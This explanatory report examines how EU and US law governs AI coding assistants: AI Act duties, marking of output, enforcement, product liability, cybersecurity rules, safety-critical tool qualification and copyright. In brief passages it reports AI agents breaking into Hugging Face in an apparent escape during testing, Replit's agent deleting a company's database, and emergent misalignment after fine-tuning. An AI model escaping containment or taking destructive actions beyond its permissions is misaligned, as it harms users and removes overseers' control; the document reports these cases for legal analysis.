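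- **Information for downstream companies**, such as the editor company, about what the model can and cannot do and how to build it into a product.
- **A copyright policy**, which must include a way to identify and respect copyright holders' refusals to let others mine their work for data.
- **A public summary of the training content**, which for a code model covers the sources of its program code as well as its text.

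None of these duties sets a minimum standard for the code a model writes. The model company could comply with all four even if half of the model's working programs contained vulnerabilities. The editor company would learn of the problem from the documentation only if the model company had tested for it, and Article 53 doesn't require a security test.

Providers of open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. To qualify, they must publish the model's parameters and information about its design and use, under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share the model. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. An editor company that builds on an open model can therefore inspect the model but has no right to the documentation. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk or the assistant, whose provider must follow the transparency rules even if the assistant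 is open-source.

### Added duties above 10^25 FLOP

Systemic risk means a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model is presumed to be that capable if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, which is 100 times the indicative threshold for counting as general-purpose.

A dense model with 100 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens would pass this threshold, since the approximation C ≈ 6 × P × D gives 6 × (100 × 10^9) × (20 × 10^12) = 1.2 × 10^25. The code model with 7 billion parameters and 5.5 trillion training tokens falls short by a factor of about 43.

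A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. It can argue that its model does not in fact pose systemic risks, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold that does. Under Article 55, the provider of a model with systemic risk must:

- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
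- report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay
- protect the model and its computers against attack and theft

The European Commission lists cyber offence and loss of control among the risks that providers of models with systemic risk must address, and coding agents raise both. But a compute threshold is a poor way to identify dangerous code models. A small model trained specifically for hacking could use far less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute and escape these duties unless the Commission designated it.

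Companies can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the duties for general-purpose models. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

### When fine-tuning makes a company a provider

The editor company might fine-tune the model to improve its assistant. Under the 2025 guidelines, it becomes the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The guidelines' indicator of such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

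Most fine-tuning uses far less compute than this. Suppose the bank trains the 7-billion-parameter code model on a billion tokens of its own code. The number of parameters stays the same, so the compute ratio equals the ratio of training tokens. One billion tokens is about 0.02% of the original 5.5 trillion, and the bank would need more than 1.8 trillion to exceed the indicator.

The 2021 Codex is a much closer case. Suppose a company other than OpenAI had fine-tuned GPT-3 into Codex under today's rules. If fine-tuning took about as much compute as the original training, as Chen and colleagues wrote, the company would be at roughly three times the indicator. Going by the number of training tokens, fine-tuning took almost exactly one third as much compute as the original training, which would put the company almost exactly at the indicator.

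The underlying test is easier to apply, because the jump in HumanEval scores from GPT-3 to Codex is a significant change in capability by any ordinary standard. The example assumes that the original model was general-purpose, though its training compute was probably below 10^23 FLOP. It also assumes that Codex remained general-purpose. If fine-tuning had left a model that could only write code, the company might have had no duties under Article 53.

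A company often can't find out how much compute went into training a commercial model. If it can't estimate the figure either, the guidelines substitute the relevant legal threshold, so the indicator becomes a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk.

A company that becomes a provider in this way has to document only its own changes, including any new training data.

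The one-third indicator is convenient, but it can miss important changes. A company could use 3 × 10^24 FLOP to modify a model that took 10^25 to train and remain below one third of the original compute, even though the modification used 30 times the compute that indicates a general-purpose model. Very small modifications can matter too. GPT-4o, for example, showed emergent misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code. The underlying test could still cover such a case, but only if someone examined the model's behaviour.

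### Why a coding assistant is not normally high-risk

The Act's strictest rules for permitted AI systems apply to those it classes as high-risk. Their providers must manage risks, check the quality of their data, keep logs, allow for human oversight, and ensure adequate accuracy and cybersecurity. A system can be high-risk because it has a purpose listed in Annex III, such as selecting job applicants or deciding who receives public benefits. It can also be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs an independent safety assessment under the laws listed in Annex I, as many medical devices do.

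Writing software is not on the list in Annex III, so the bank's assistant is not normally high-risk. This remains true if developers use it to write high-risk software, because classification depends on each system's own purpose. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes that AI systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness are high-risk. If the bank used the assistant to build a program that decides who gets a loan, the assistant would still not be high-risk. The loan program would be, as it would if people had written every line.

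The loan program also has to be an AI system. A program that learns from past loans to predict defaults clearly is one. A short list of if-then rules may not be, because the Act's preamble excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons". If the assistant proposed the rules, people did not define them alone. But the finished program still infers nothing, which seems to matter more because the Act's definition depends on what a system does when it runs. Discriminatory rules could then escape the high-risk requirements, although discrimination law still applies. This gap matters in practice because Bui and colleagues found that models often use sensitive attributes in such programs.

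**Monitoring the bank's developers** could make the assistant high-risk. Annex III lists systems intended to monitor and evaluate workers' performance as high-risk, and an assistant records who accepted which suggestions and how much code each person merged. If the bank configures it to rank developers for promotion, the bank changes the assistant's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25. The editor company does not have to help the bank comply if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses in advance.

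Agents that operate live systems are harder to classify. An agent that writes software for a power company is an ordinary programming tool. If the company relies on an agent to detect faults and reconfigure the live grid to prevent accidents, the agent may be a safety component of critical infrastructure, which Annex III also covers. Both agents could use the same model and harness.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, the first substantive amendment to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems with a purpose listed in Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. The bank could therefore have more than a year before these rules apply to its loan program.

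### Which outputs need a mark

Since 2 August 2026, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video have had to mark the output as AI-generated in a form that software can detect. Systems already on the market before that date had until 2 December, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS. A company that makes a code editor can rely on a marking method built into the model, but it remains responsible for showing that it complies.

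AI-generated source code does not need to be marked as such. The European Commission explains that marking is meant to protect people from deception and manipulation and to preserve trust in information, whereas source code is meant for computers to interpret or run. The exemption covers programming languages, database queries and configuration files. It "may also include" comments written in ordinary language if they are an integral part of the code.

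This is compatible with the Commission's position that code counts as text when deciding whether a model is general-purpose. That classification depends on what a model can do, and a model that generates code may be able to do a great deal, whereas marking depends on whether output could mislead the people who see it.

The guidelines do not specify exactly how to treat separate documentation. The law firm William Fry reads the exemption as covering comments inside code but not manuals or explanations that the assistant writes separately. Conventus Law read the May draft the same way and gave README files, the introductory documents in most software projects, as an example of text that needs a mark. The table applies this reading to the assistant's output.

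| Output | Machine-readable mark? |
|---|---|
| A Python function or database query | No |
| A comment inside the function | Probably not |
| The agent's intermediate reasoning or a browser action | No |
| A public README file or user manual | Probably |
| An explanation in the chat window | Probably |
| Technical notes that stay inside the bank | No, if they meet the conditions for internal business use |

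Internal business use has three conditions: the output must be purely technical, only a limited group of professionals within the organisations involved may see it, and safeguards must prevent its use outside. Technical notes for the bank's own developers could qualify, but they would need a mark if the bank published them with its software.

The Commission exempts markup languages, which include HTML, the language of web pages, from the marking requirement. But an HTML page written by an agent may also contain text for customers to read, such as product descriptions. If the whole file were exempt, a provider could avoid marking any text by putting it in a web page. The more sensible reading is that the exemption covers the HTML instructions but not the descriptions.

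### Should AI-written code be traceable?

The Commission's reason for exempting code concerns deception, but tracing code to the model that wrote it could also help with security. Suppose researchers discover that a particular model often omits a check when it copies data. A bank that knows which functions the model wrote might have to inspect 400 functions instead of 40,000. Reliable marks would also improve estimates of how much code AI agents write.

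A mark reading only "AI-generated" would be much less useful. In a company like the one He and colleagues studied, where nearly every pull request ended up with an AI label, it would barely narrow a search. Security results also differ so much between agents that a reviewer needs to know which model wrote the code. Reviewers might also check marked code carefully and trust unmarked code too much, even though people write vulnerabilities too.

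Marking the code itself is technically difficult. A common kind of text watermark makes the model choose certain tokens slightly more often, in a pattern that a detector can recognise. It works best where several tokens would do equally well. Code has fewer such choices than English, because the rules of the programming language and the names already in use determine many of the tokens. Renaming variables or restructuring the program afterwards can remove much of the pattern.

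A better option for security is to record the model and its version in the project's history, which many agents already do in part by signing their changes. This doesn't alter the code, and the record survives later edits. But people can delete the record or copy code without it, so it would help a bank that wants to trace its own software more than a regulator looking for unmarked code. It could also help managers monitor individual programmers, which again raises the problem of high-risk use.

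### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, request access to a model for testing, and require a provider to reduce a risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The European Commission calls technical discussions with providers its "first tool of choice" and keeps the formal powers for cases that discussions do not resolve.

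The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies received them, according to Global Relay's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55.

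The summer's break-ins were the first hard test of the new powers. Gao (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face incident from a company's blog post. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that a Commission spokesman said in September the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases.

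Euronews reported in October that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered the documents insufficient (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the EU's requests for information addressed security, external evaluation and the monitoring of how models are used.

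Lawyers dispute whether the Act's exemption for testing before release covers the break-ins. Tests in real-world conditions are not exempt, which might bring the break-ins under the Act, but "real-world conditions" suggests a planned trial, and nobody had planned for the agents to reach Hugging Face. The argument for exemption is strongest for the internal research model that did most of the Hugging Face break-in, and weaker for models already on the market. Providers of those models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and an escape during a test is evidence about those risks even if the test was exempt.

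The AI Office has few people for this work. The unit with the new powers had 36 staff in late July (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), about one for each company that received a request in August. Agence Europe had earlier reported that 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety. The office was adding 38 people as enforcement began (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). National enforcement was behind schedule. Gao notes that by March only eight member states had told the Commission which authority would be their contact point, although the deadline was August 2025.

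Companies that build on general-purpose models can help detect violations because they see the providers' documentation. The AI Office has opened a dedicated channel for their complaints and treats them as confidential. If the model company refused to explain its model's limitations, the editor company could file a complaint identifying the facts and the rules involved. It might hesitate, since its product depends on continued access to the model. The bank is only a deployer, so it could not use this channel and would have to take any complaint about the assistant to the national authority.

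## Who answers for generated code

The AI Act sets duties for companies that supply or use AI, but it doesn't compensate people harmed by generated code. Responsibility for that harm falls under three other areas of law. Product liability covers harm caused by faulty software, security law covers vulnerabilities in software in use, and copyright law covers code that the model copied from someone else.

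One small program can involve all three. Suppose a florist who can't program asks a coding agent for a phone app that deletes duplicate photos. It works on a few test pictures, and the florist sells it for €2 under the shop's name. The app compares only file names, so when a customer has two different pictures called `IMG_0001`, it deletes one of them. It also has a vulnerability that lets strangers download users' pictures, and 30 of its lines match someone else's project.

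In all three areas, whoever ships the software is normally responsible for it, whatever tool wrote the code. The florist decided to release the app, receives the money and can withdraw the app. A customer can't find out whether a programmer, a contractor or an agent wrote the faulty line, and would be worse protected if responsibility depended on that.

The florist can't read the code and so can't make the check the rule requires, but could pay a programmer to test the app, take out insurance or keep the app private. A rule that excused ignorance would reward people for publishing software they did not understand.

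### Compensation under EU law

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (Directive (EU) 2024/2853, adopted in 2024) makes manufacturers liable without fault, so an injured person has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. The directive covers products that reach the market after 8 December 2026. The original text said "after 9 December", which left products launched on the 9th under neither the old law nor the new one, and a correction in May 2026 fixed this.

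Software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a phone or in the cloud. A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has someone else develop it, or puts their own name on it, so the florist is a manufacturer even if the agent wrote every line. A product is defective if it lacks the safety the public is entitled to expect, and an app that deletes the wrong photos is fairly clearly defective. If the customer pays a specialist €300 to recover the pictures, the florist is liable for that amount.

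The result changes with the facts:

| Change to the case | Can the customer claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| The customer has a free backup of the photos | Probably not, because there is no financial loss |
| The customer is a photographer and the photos are for work | No, because the directive excludes data used professionally |
| The app is free but promotes the shop | Yes, because the supply is still commercial |
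| The florist shares it as open-source software, as a hobby | No |
| The app leaks the photos instead of deleting them | No, but data protection law may apply |
| A later update from the florist introduces the bug | Yes |

The florist can't escape liability by arguing that a non-programmer couldn't have found the fault. The defence for defects that nobody could have discovered depends on the state of scientific and technical knowledge, and programmers have long known that two different files can share a name.

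Customers may struggle to prove how a program failed, so the directive lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence if a claim is plausible. This evidence could include the florist's prompts and the agent's logs. If the manufacturer refuses, the court must presume that the product was defective. It must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the customer shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

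The directive does not cover most of the losses that businesses worry about. Only natural persons can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or loss of private data. Discrimination and lost revenue do not count by themselves, so a shop whose payments stopped for a day could not claim. Jason Lemkin's company could not have claimed under it when Replit's agent deleted its database, because the records were for professional use.

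Liability is less obvious when a company writes software for itself, but the directive also covers people who develop a product for their own use and put it into service commercially. If a climbing centre had an agent write the software for its automatic gates, and a gate injured a visitor, the centre could be liable as a manufacturer. *Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026), a guide for small Austrian businesses, however, treats home-made tools as outside the rules as long as their maker does not supply them to anyone. That is probably right for a program that sorts invoices, which is unlikely to injure anyone.

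Countries have to pass national laws to put the directive into effect, and many are late. By late summer only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Januschewsky reports that Germany published its law in October, but that Austria's parliament had not received a government bill by 4 December. Courts can't normally apply a directive directly against a private company, so customers in the slower countries may have to rely on the older rules for a while.

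### Whether the assistant's maker is liable

An assistant is software too, so the company that makes it is a manufacturer. The company's liability is clearest when the agent itself does the damage. If someone asks an agent to tidy a home computer and it deletes the family photos, the agent is the product that caused the loss. A notice that "AI can make mistakes" would not be enough to protect the company, because under the preamble to the EU directive, warnings can't make an otherwise defective product safe. According to the preamble, manufacturers also remain liable for products they design with the ability to develop unexpected behaviour.

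The florist's customer would have a harder case against the agent's maker, because the damage came from the app. The customer could argue that the generated code was a defective component of the app, since a component's maker can be liable alongside the product's maker. The agent's maker could reply that the preamble excludes "the mere source code of software" from the definition of a product because it counts as information. This may not succeed, because the code was running as part of the app when it deleted the photos.

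The other reply depends on the prompt, because a component maker is not liable for a defect that comes from the product manufacturer's instructions. If the florist asked for an app that deletes photos with the same name, the defect came from the prompt, but if the request was to delete duplicates, it came from the agent's use of names to identify them.

The customer could also argue that the agent is defective because it writes unsafe programs. A court would then have to decide how safe the public may expect a programming tool's output to be, when even the best agents often write vulnerable code. No court has yet applied the directive, so the answer is uncertain. If both the florist and the agent's maker were liable, the customer could claim the full €300 from either, and the two would settle their shares afterwards.

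There is a good economic argument for holding the agent's maker liable, because the maker can correct a common fault for all users at once, while each florist can correct only one app. But the maker doesn't know whether a sorting function will end up in a photo app or a hospital. If it had to pay for harm from every later use, hobbyists would in effect pay for the risks of hospitals. Liability for the agent's own actions avoids much of this problem, because the maker knows more about those risks and can limit the agent's permissions.

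In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made some of the excluded claims easier by helping people prove fault, including in discrimination claims. It withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, while the centre-right considered the AI Act sufficient. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own.

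### American law and vendors' contracts

The United States has no single product-liability law. Most states hold manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, but courts disagree about whether software is a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product-liability claims over the design of Character.AI's chatbot app proceed, which suggests that some courts will accept such claims against AI companies. An injured person can also sue for negligence, and selling an app that nobody competent has checked may itself be negligent. Under the economic loss rule, however, American courts generally don't let people use these claims to recover purely financial losses, so they have to rely on a contract instead.

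Those contracts favour the providers, who usually supply their assistants "as is" and limit their own liability. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, for example, capped its liability at $100 or the fees from the previous 12 months, whichever was greater. A subscriber who had paid $20 a month for a year could recover at most $240, even if the loss was $50,000. Large customers can sometimes negotiate a higher cap.

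Companies that offer agents to their own customers may pass on the risk in the same way. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that the bank JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes.

Under the EU directive, a contract can't limit what an injured person can claim, so the florist's terms of sale can't remove the customer's right to the €300. But if the florist pays and then tries to recover the money from the agent's maker, the outcome depends on national law and their contract, and the cap may apply. In practice this leaves small publishers with much of the risk, because they have to pay their customers in full but have limited rights against the much larger company whose tool made the mistake.

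### Security after release

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act deals with vulnerabilities before they cause harm. It applies to hardware and software that people use with a connection to a device or network. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), which summarises Commission guidance from July, software is covered if users download or install it, but usually not if it runs only on the supplier's computers. The florist's app is covered if it uses a data connection, as is an agent that runs on the user's own computer. An assistant available only through a web browser would usually not be covered.

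Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The Brussels Times' *EU mandates rapid disclosure of cyber vulnerabilities in digital products* (2026) sets out the deadlines. Suppose the florist learns at 9 a.m. on Monday that strangers are downloading customers' photos. An early warning is due within 24 hours, by 9 a.m. on Tuesday, and a full notification by 9 a.m. on Thursday. The final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available, or within a month for a severe incident. Manufacturers file these reports on a single platform launched by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency (Markovic, 2026, *ENISA launched the CRA Single Reporting Platform for actively exploited vulnerabilities*).

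This duty also applies to older products, including those the manufacturer no longer supports. However, Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations* (2026) explains that manufacturers only have to report problems they know about and don't need to search their old products for them. This makes the duty weaker for non-programmers, because a florist who can't recognise an attack doesn't have to report it.

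The other duties begin on 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will have to assess security risks, test their products regularly and deal with vulnerabilities, normally for at least five years. They will also have to take due care in choosing components from other suppliers, which would include the packages an agent adds to a project. Generated code is probably not a third-party component in this sense, but the whole product has to meet the requirements anyway. The maximum fine is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, although small companies can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline.

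Most of these duties will not apply to an app already on sale by then unless its maker substantially modifies it. Correcting how the florist's app compares photos would probably not count as a substantial modification, but adding a feature that shares albums online probably would, because it changes the security risk. A non-programmer could take on years of legal duties with a single prompt, since an agent can add such a feature in an afternoon.

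The security rules also affect compensation. Under the product liability directive, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breaks a mandatory safety rule intended to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. If a vulnerability lets an attacker wipe a customer's phone and the product breached the Cyber Resilience Act, the customer might not have to prove the defect. The United States has no comparable security law for software in general.

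### Trusting a tool in safety-critical work

Compensation is a poor safeguard for software that controls brakes or a reactor, so manufacturers in these sectors have to show that the software is safe before they use or sell it. Part of this work is tool qualification, which means producing evidence that a development tool can be trusted or that later checks will catch its errors. ISO 26262, the standard for road vehicles, includes a method for deciding how much evidence a tool needs.

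The manufacturer first asks whether a fault in the tool could introduce a safety-related error into the product or fail to detect one. If so, the manufacturer asks how likely the rest of the development process is to prevent or catch the error. The answers determine the tool confidence level (TCL). The name is slightly misleading, because a higher level means the tool needs more evidence, not that it deserves more trust.

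| Could a tool error affect safety? | Confidence that the process will prevent or catch it | Level | Qualification |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Not relevant | TCL1 | None |
| Yes | High | TCL1 | None |
| Yes | Medium | TCL2 | Required |
| Yes | Low | TCL3 | Required, with the strictest methods |

Suppose a carmaker uses a code model to write a function that calculates a car's speed from the rotation of its wheels. The specification gives the wheel radius in millimetres, but the model treats the number as centimetres, so the calculated speed is ten times too high. If the brakes rely on this value, the error affects safety.

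In one version of the process, an engineer who did not use the model writes tests from the specification, a second engineer reviews the code, and the team tries the code in a real car. The first test would reveal the error, and checks this thorough may justify TCL1. If so, the carmaker doesn't have to qualify the model, because it checks the generated code as it would a new employee's work.

In another version, the same model writes both the function and its tests. It may make the same mistake in both, and the tests would then pass. If the only other check is a quick review, confidence in catching the error is low and the model is rated TCL3.

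Independent tests can leave far fewer errors than tests from the model that wrote the code, even when the code is equally good. Suppose 2% of the model's functions contain an error and reviewers catch 60% of the errors. If independent tests catch 90% of the rest, eight functions in 10,000 still contain an error (0.02 × 0.4 × 0.1). If tests from the same model catch only half of the rest, the figure is 40. ISO 26262 doesn't specify what rate counts as high confidence, so the manufacturer has to justify its own judgement. Relying on review alone is risky, given the evidence that reviewers often miss faults that pass the tests.

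At TCL2 or TCL3, the manufacturer can use four kinds of evidence to qualify the tool: a record of successful use, an assessment of how its developer built it, tests of the tool itself, or development of the tool under a safety standard. For TCL3 tools and the most dangerous functions, the standard favours the last two.

Code models fit all four badly. Providers replace their models every few months, so a record of use is soon out of date. Carmakers usually can't inspect how a provider trained its model. Tests can't cover all the requests a model might receive, and small changes in wording can change whether the answer is correct. No leading provider has developed its general model under a vehicle safety standard.

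Carmakers have long used other tools that generate code, such as those that convert a control diagram into C. These tools are much easier to qualify than code models because they follow fixed rules and their input has an exact meaning. For code models, the practical route is to make the later checks strong enough for TCL1. The model then saves less time, since the manufacturer still has to do all the checking, but this approach doesn't depend on anyone understanding the model.

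### Aircraft, medical devices and nuclear plants

Aviation has a similar rule. DO-178C, the 2011 standard that American and European regulators accept for aircraft software, requires a company to qualify a tool if the tool replaces or reduces a required step and nobody verifies its output. A code model therefore needs no qualification if engineers fully verify what it writes. If they skip part of that work, the companion standard DO-330 applies. Its strictest level, which a code model could hardly meet, covers tools that could put errors into the most critical flight software.

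Aviation regulators have published more about AI that runs in aircraft than about AI that writes aircraft software. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 concept paper on machine learning and the US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap of the same year both concentrate on the AI systems themselves. The software standard DO-178C has no specific rules for language models, which did not exist in their present form when it was published.

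Medical-device makers must follow a documented process for the software in their devices, and in the United States they must also validate the software they use in production or quality control. Guidance that the US Food and Drug Administration completed in September 2025 lets them match the amount of testing to the risk. These rules would apply to a code model used for such work, but they don't set a standard for the code it writes. The main international standard for medical software, IEC 62304, doesn't mention language models either, so a device maker has to apply the general rules and defend the result to the regulator.

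The 2006 nuclear industry standard IEC 60880 covers development tools, including conventional code generators, for the most important safety software. Regulators in Canada, Britain and the United States published joint principles on AI in September 2024, but these concern AI systems in nuclear applications and include no specific test for ordinary code that a language model wrote.

The existing rules in all three sectors neither ban nor specifically approve generated code. They apply to the finished software and the evidence for it, so a manufacturer may use generated code if it can produce the same evidence as for human code. Specific guidance would be most useful on how independent a check is when one model writes the code and another reviews it, a question that did not arise when the older standards were written.

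### How often models copy code

Copyright protects the code a programmer writes, but not the underlying method. Anyone may write a function that compares photos, but copying 30 distinctive lines of someone else's function can infringe copyright even if the copier doesn't know where they came from.

In 2021, Chen and colleagues cited a GitHub study in which fewer than 0.1% of Codex's outputs appeared to match its training data exactly. Most of those matches were expressions that appear in many programs. The figure is now mainly of historical interest because it concerns an old model and does not count copies with small changes, such as renamed variables.

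Later studies found more copying. In *LiCoEval* (2024), Xu, Gao and colleagues tested 14 models and counted outputs that were strikingly similar to existing open-source code, meaning they were unlikely to have been written independently. Even the best models produced such code in 0.88% to 2.01% of cases, and most models failed to give accurate licence information. In *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2024), Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen tried to extract training data. They recovered 47% of the samples they had identified as potentially extractable from one CodeGen model.

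The 47% figure measures what a model can reproduce when given the right prompt, not how often it copies in ordinary use. The *LiCoEval* figures are closer to ordinary use, but they also depend on the choice of tasks. Compagna found memorised fixes in security tests, which shows that newer models can still reproduce whole passages, at least from well-known projects.

### Doe v. GitHub

The main American lawsuit over code models began in November 2022, when anonymous programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot and Codex. According to Knowing Machines' *Doe 1 v. GitHub*, they relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) and several other claims, most of which Judge Jon Tigar dismissed in May 2023. They did not sue for ordinary copyright infringement. The DMCA prohibits removing copyright information, such as the author's name and the licence, in ways that would help infringement.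 The programmers argue that the models reproduce their code without this information.

In June 2024 Tigar also dismissed the remaining DMCA claims, because the programmers had not shown that Copilot produced identical copies of their work. He then allowed an early appeal on whether the law requires such "identicality" (Sinatra, 2024, *How A 9th Circ. Identicality Ruling Could Affect AI Cos*). The appeal did not include claims that the companies had broken open-source licences.

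Whether the DMCA covers near copies or only identical ones could affect many AI companies. If only identical copies count, a model that removes the author's name and renames one variable may avoid the law. If near copies also count, the potential damages are large, because the DMCA allows $2,500 to $25,000 per violation, and 10,000 violations would cost at least $25 million. Counting near copies could also catch programmers who adapt a few lines from a public example without repeating its notice.

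The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, heard the case on 11 February 2026. Miller and Robertson's *Developers asking to revive US copyright claim against AI companies* (2026) describes the judges as sceptical of the programmers' case, and Bloomberg Law's *Copyright Suit Over Github, AI Coding Tool Vexes Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports that the judges questioned where to draw the legal lines. The court had not published a decision by May 2026, according to the *Doe 1 v. Github* case page on ChatGPT Is Eating the World.

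Even if GitHub wins the appeal, which concerns missing copyright notices, the owner of a copied function could still sue a user for ordinary copyright infringement.

The copyright owner might also sue the model's provider. In *Cox v. Sony*, the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold a company liable for its users' infringement by requiring proof of intent. Help Net Security's *GitHub lays out copyright liability changes and upcoming DMCA review for developers* (2026) explains that platforms therefore don't have to check everything they host in advance. The ruling is less helpful to a company whose model produces infringing code than to a site that stores it, because the owner can argue that the company did the copying itself. In November 2025, a Munich court accepted a similar argument about song lyrics, holding OpenAI responsible, rather than its users, when simple prompts made ChatGPT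 reproduce the lyrics. That was a lower court's decision, and it is unclear whether other courts will apply the same reasoning to code.

### Licences and indemnities

Most public code comes with an open-source licence. The MIT licence lets anyone use the code, even in a commercial product, as long as they keep the copyright notice. The GNU General Public License (GPL) also requires anyone who distributes a program based on GPL code to offer the program's source code under the same licence, a condition known as copyleft.

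If the 30 matching lines in the florist's app came from an MIT-licensed project, adding the missing notice would probably solve the problem. If they came from a GPL-licensed project, the florist would have to release the app's source code or replace the lines, and might still owe damages for past sales. The licence matters only if the lines are original enough for copyright to protect them. A standard loop that thousands of programmers have written the same way probably isn't original enough.

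Tools can catch some copied code. GitHub lets Copilot users block suggestions that match public code or see where the code came from, and companies can scan finished programs for known open-source code. Exact matching works best on verbatim copies, which are the easiest to prove in court, but it can miss code the model has rewritten slightly. The AI Act's requirement for a copyright policy concerns how providers train models, so it doesn't guarantee that a given suggestion is safe to use.

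Several vendors also offer an indemnity, a promise to defend a customer against copyright claims and pay the resulting costs. Microsoft extended one to paying Copilot customers in 2023, and OpenAI and Anthropic offer similar protection to business customers. This protection is usually conditional. The customer may have to keep the matching filter on, and the vendor may refuse to pay if the customer altered the output or should have known that it infringed. Free accounts are usually not covered.

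These indemnities cover copying but not faulty code. A company could therefore be fully protected if an assistant copies a harmless function, but recover only a few hundred dollars if the assistant writes a new one that destroys customers' data. Vendors probably make this distinction because they can estimate and reduce the risk of copying with filters, whereas the cost of a bug depends on what each customer does with the code.

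### Who owns the code

Vendors' terms usually give users whatever rights the vendor has in the output. The common qualification "if any" matters because a company can't transfer a copyright that doesn't exist.

American copyright requires a human author. In January 2025 the US Copyright Office concluded that, with the technology available then, prompts alone do not give users enough control to make them authors of the output. A person can still own the copyright in parts they write, substantial changes they make and a creative arrangement of generated pieces. A programmer who designs a system and rewrites much of an agent's code therefore has a reasonable claim to the result. The florist, who only described the app, probably owns no US copyright in its code.

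EU law protects a program if it is its author's "own intellectual creation", which also points to a human author. In Britain, however, a 1988 provision gives copyright in computer-generated works to the person who made the necessary arrangements. That person might be the florist, but the government has consulted on removing the provision.

A lack of copyright hurts public projects more than companies that keep their source code private, because trade-secret law still protects private code against theft. Copyleft works only because the author owns the copyright and can attach conditions to the code's use. If an agent wrote a whole file and nobody owns the copyright, a competitor could copy that file from a GPL project into a closed product without breaking the licence. To tell which files are exposed, a project would need to know which ones an agent wrote, and many projects keep no reliable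 record.
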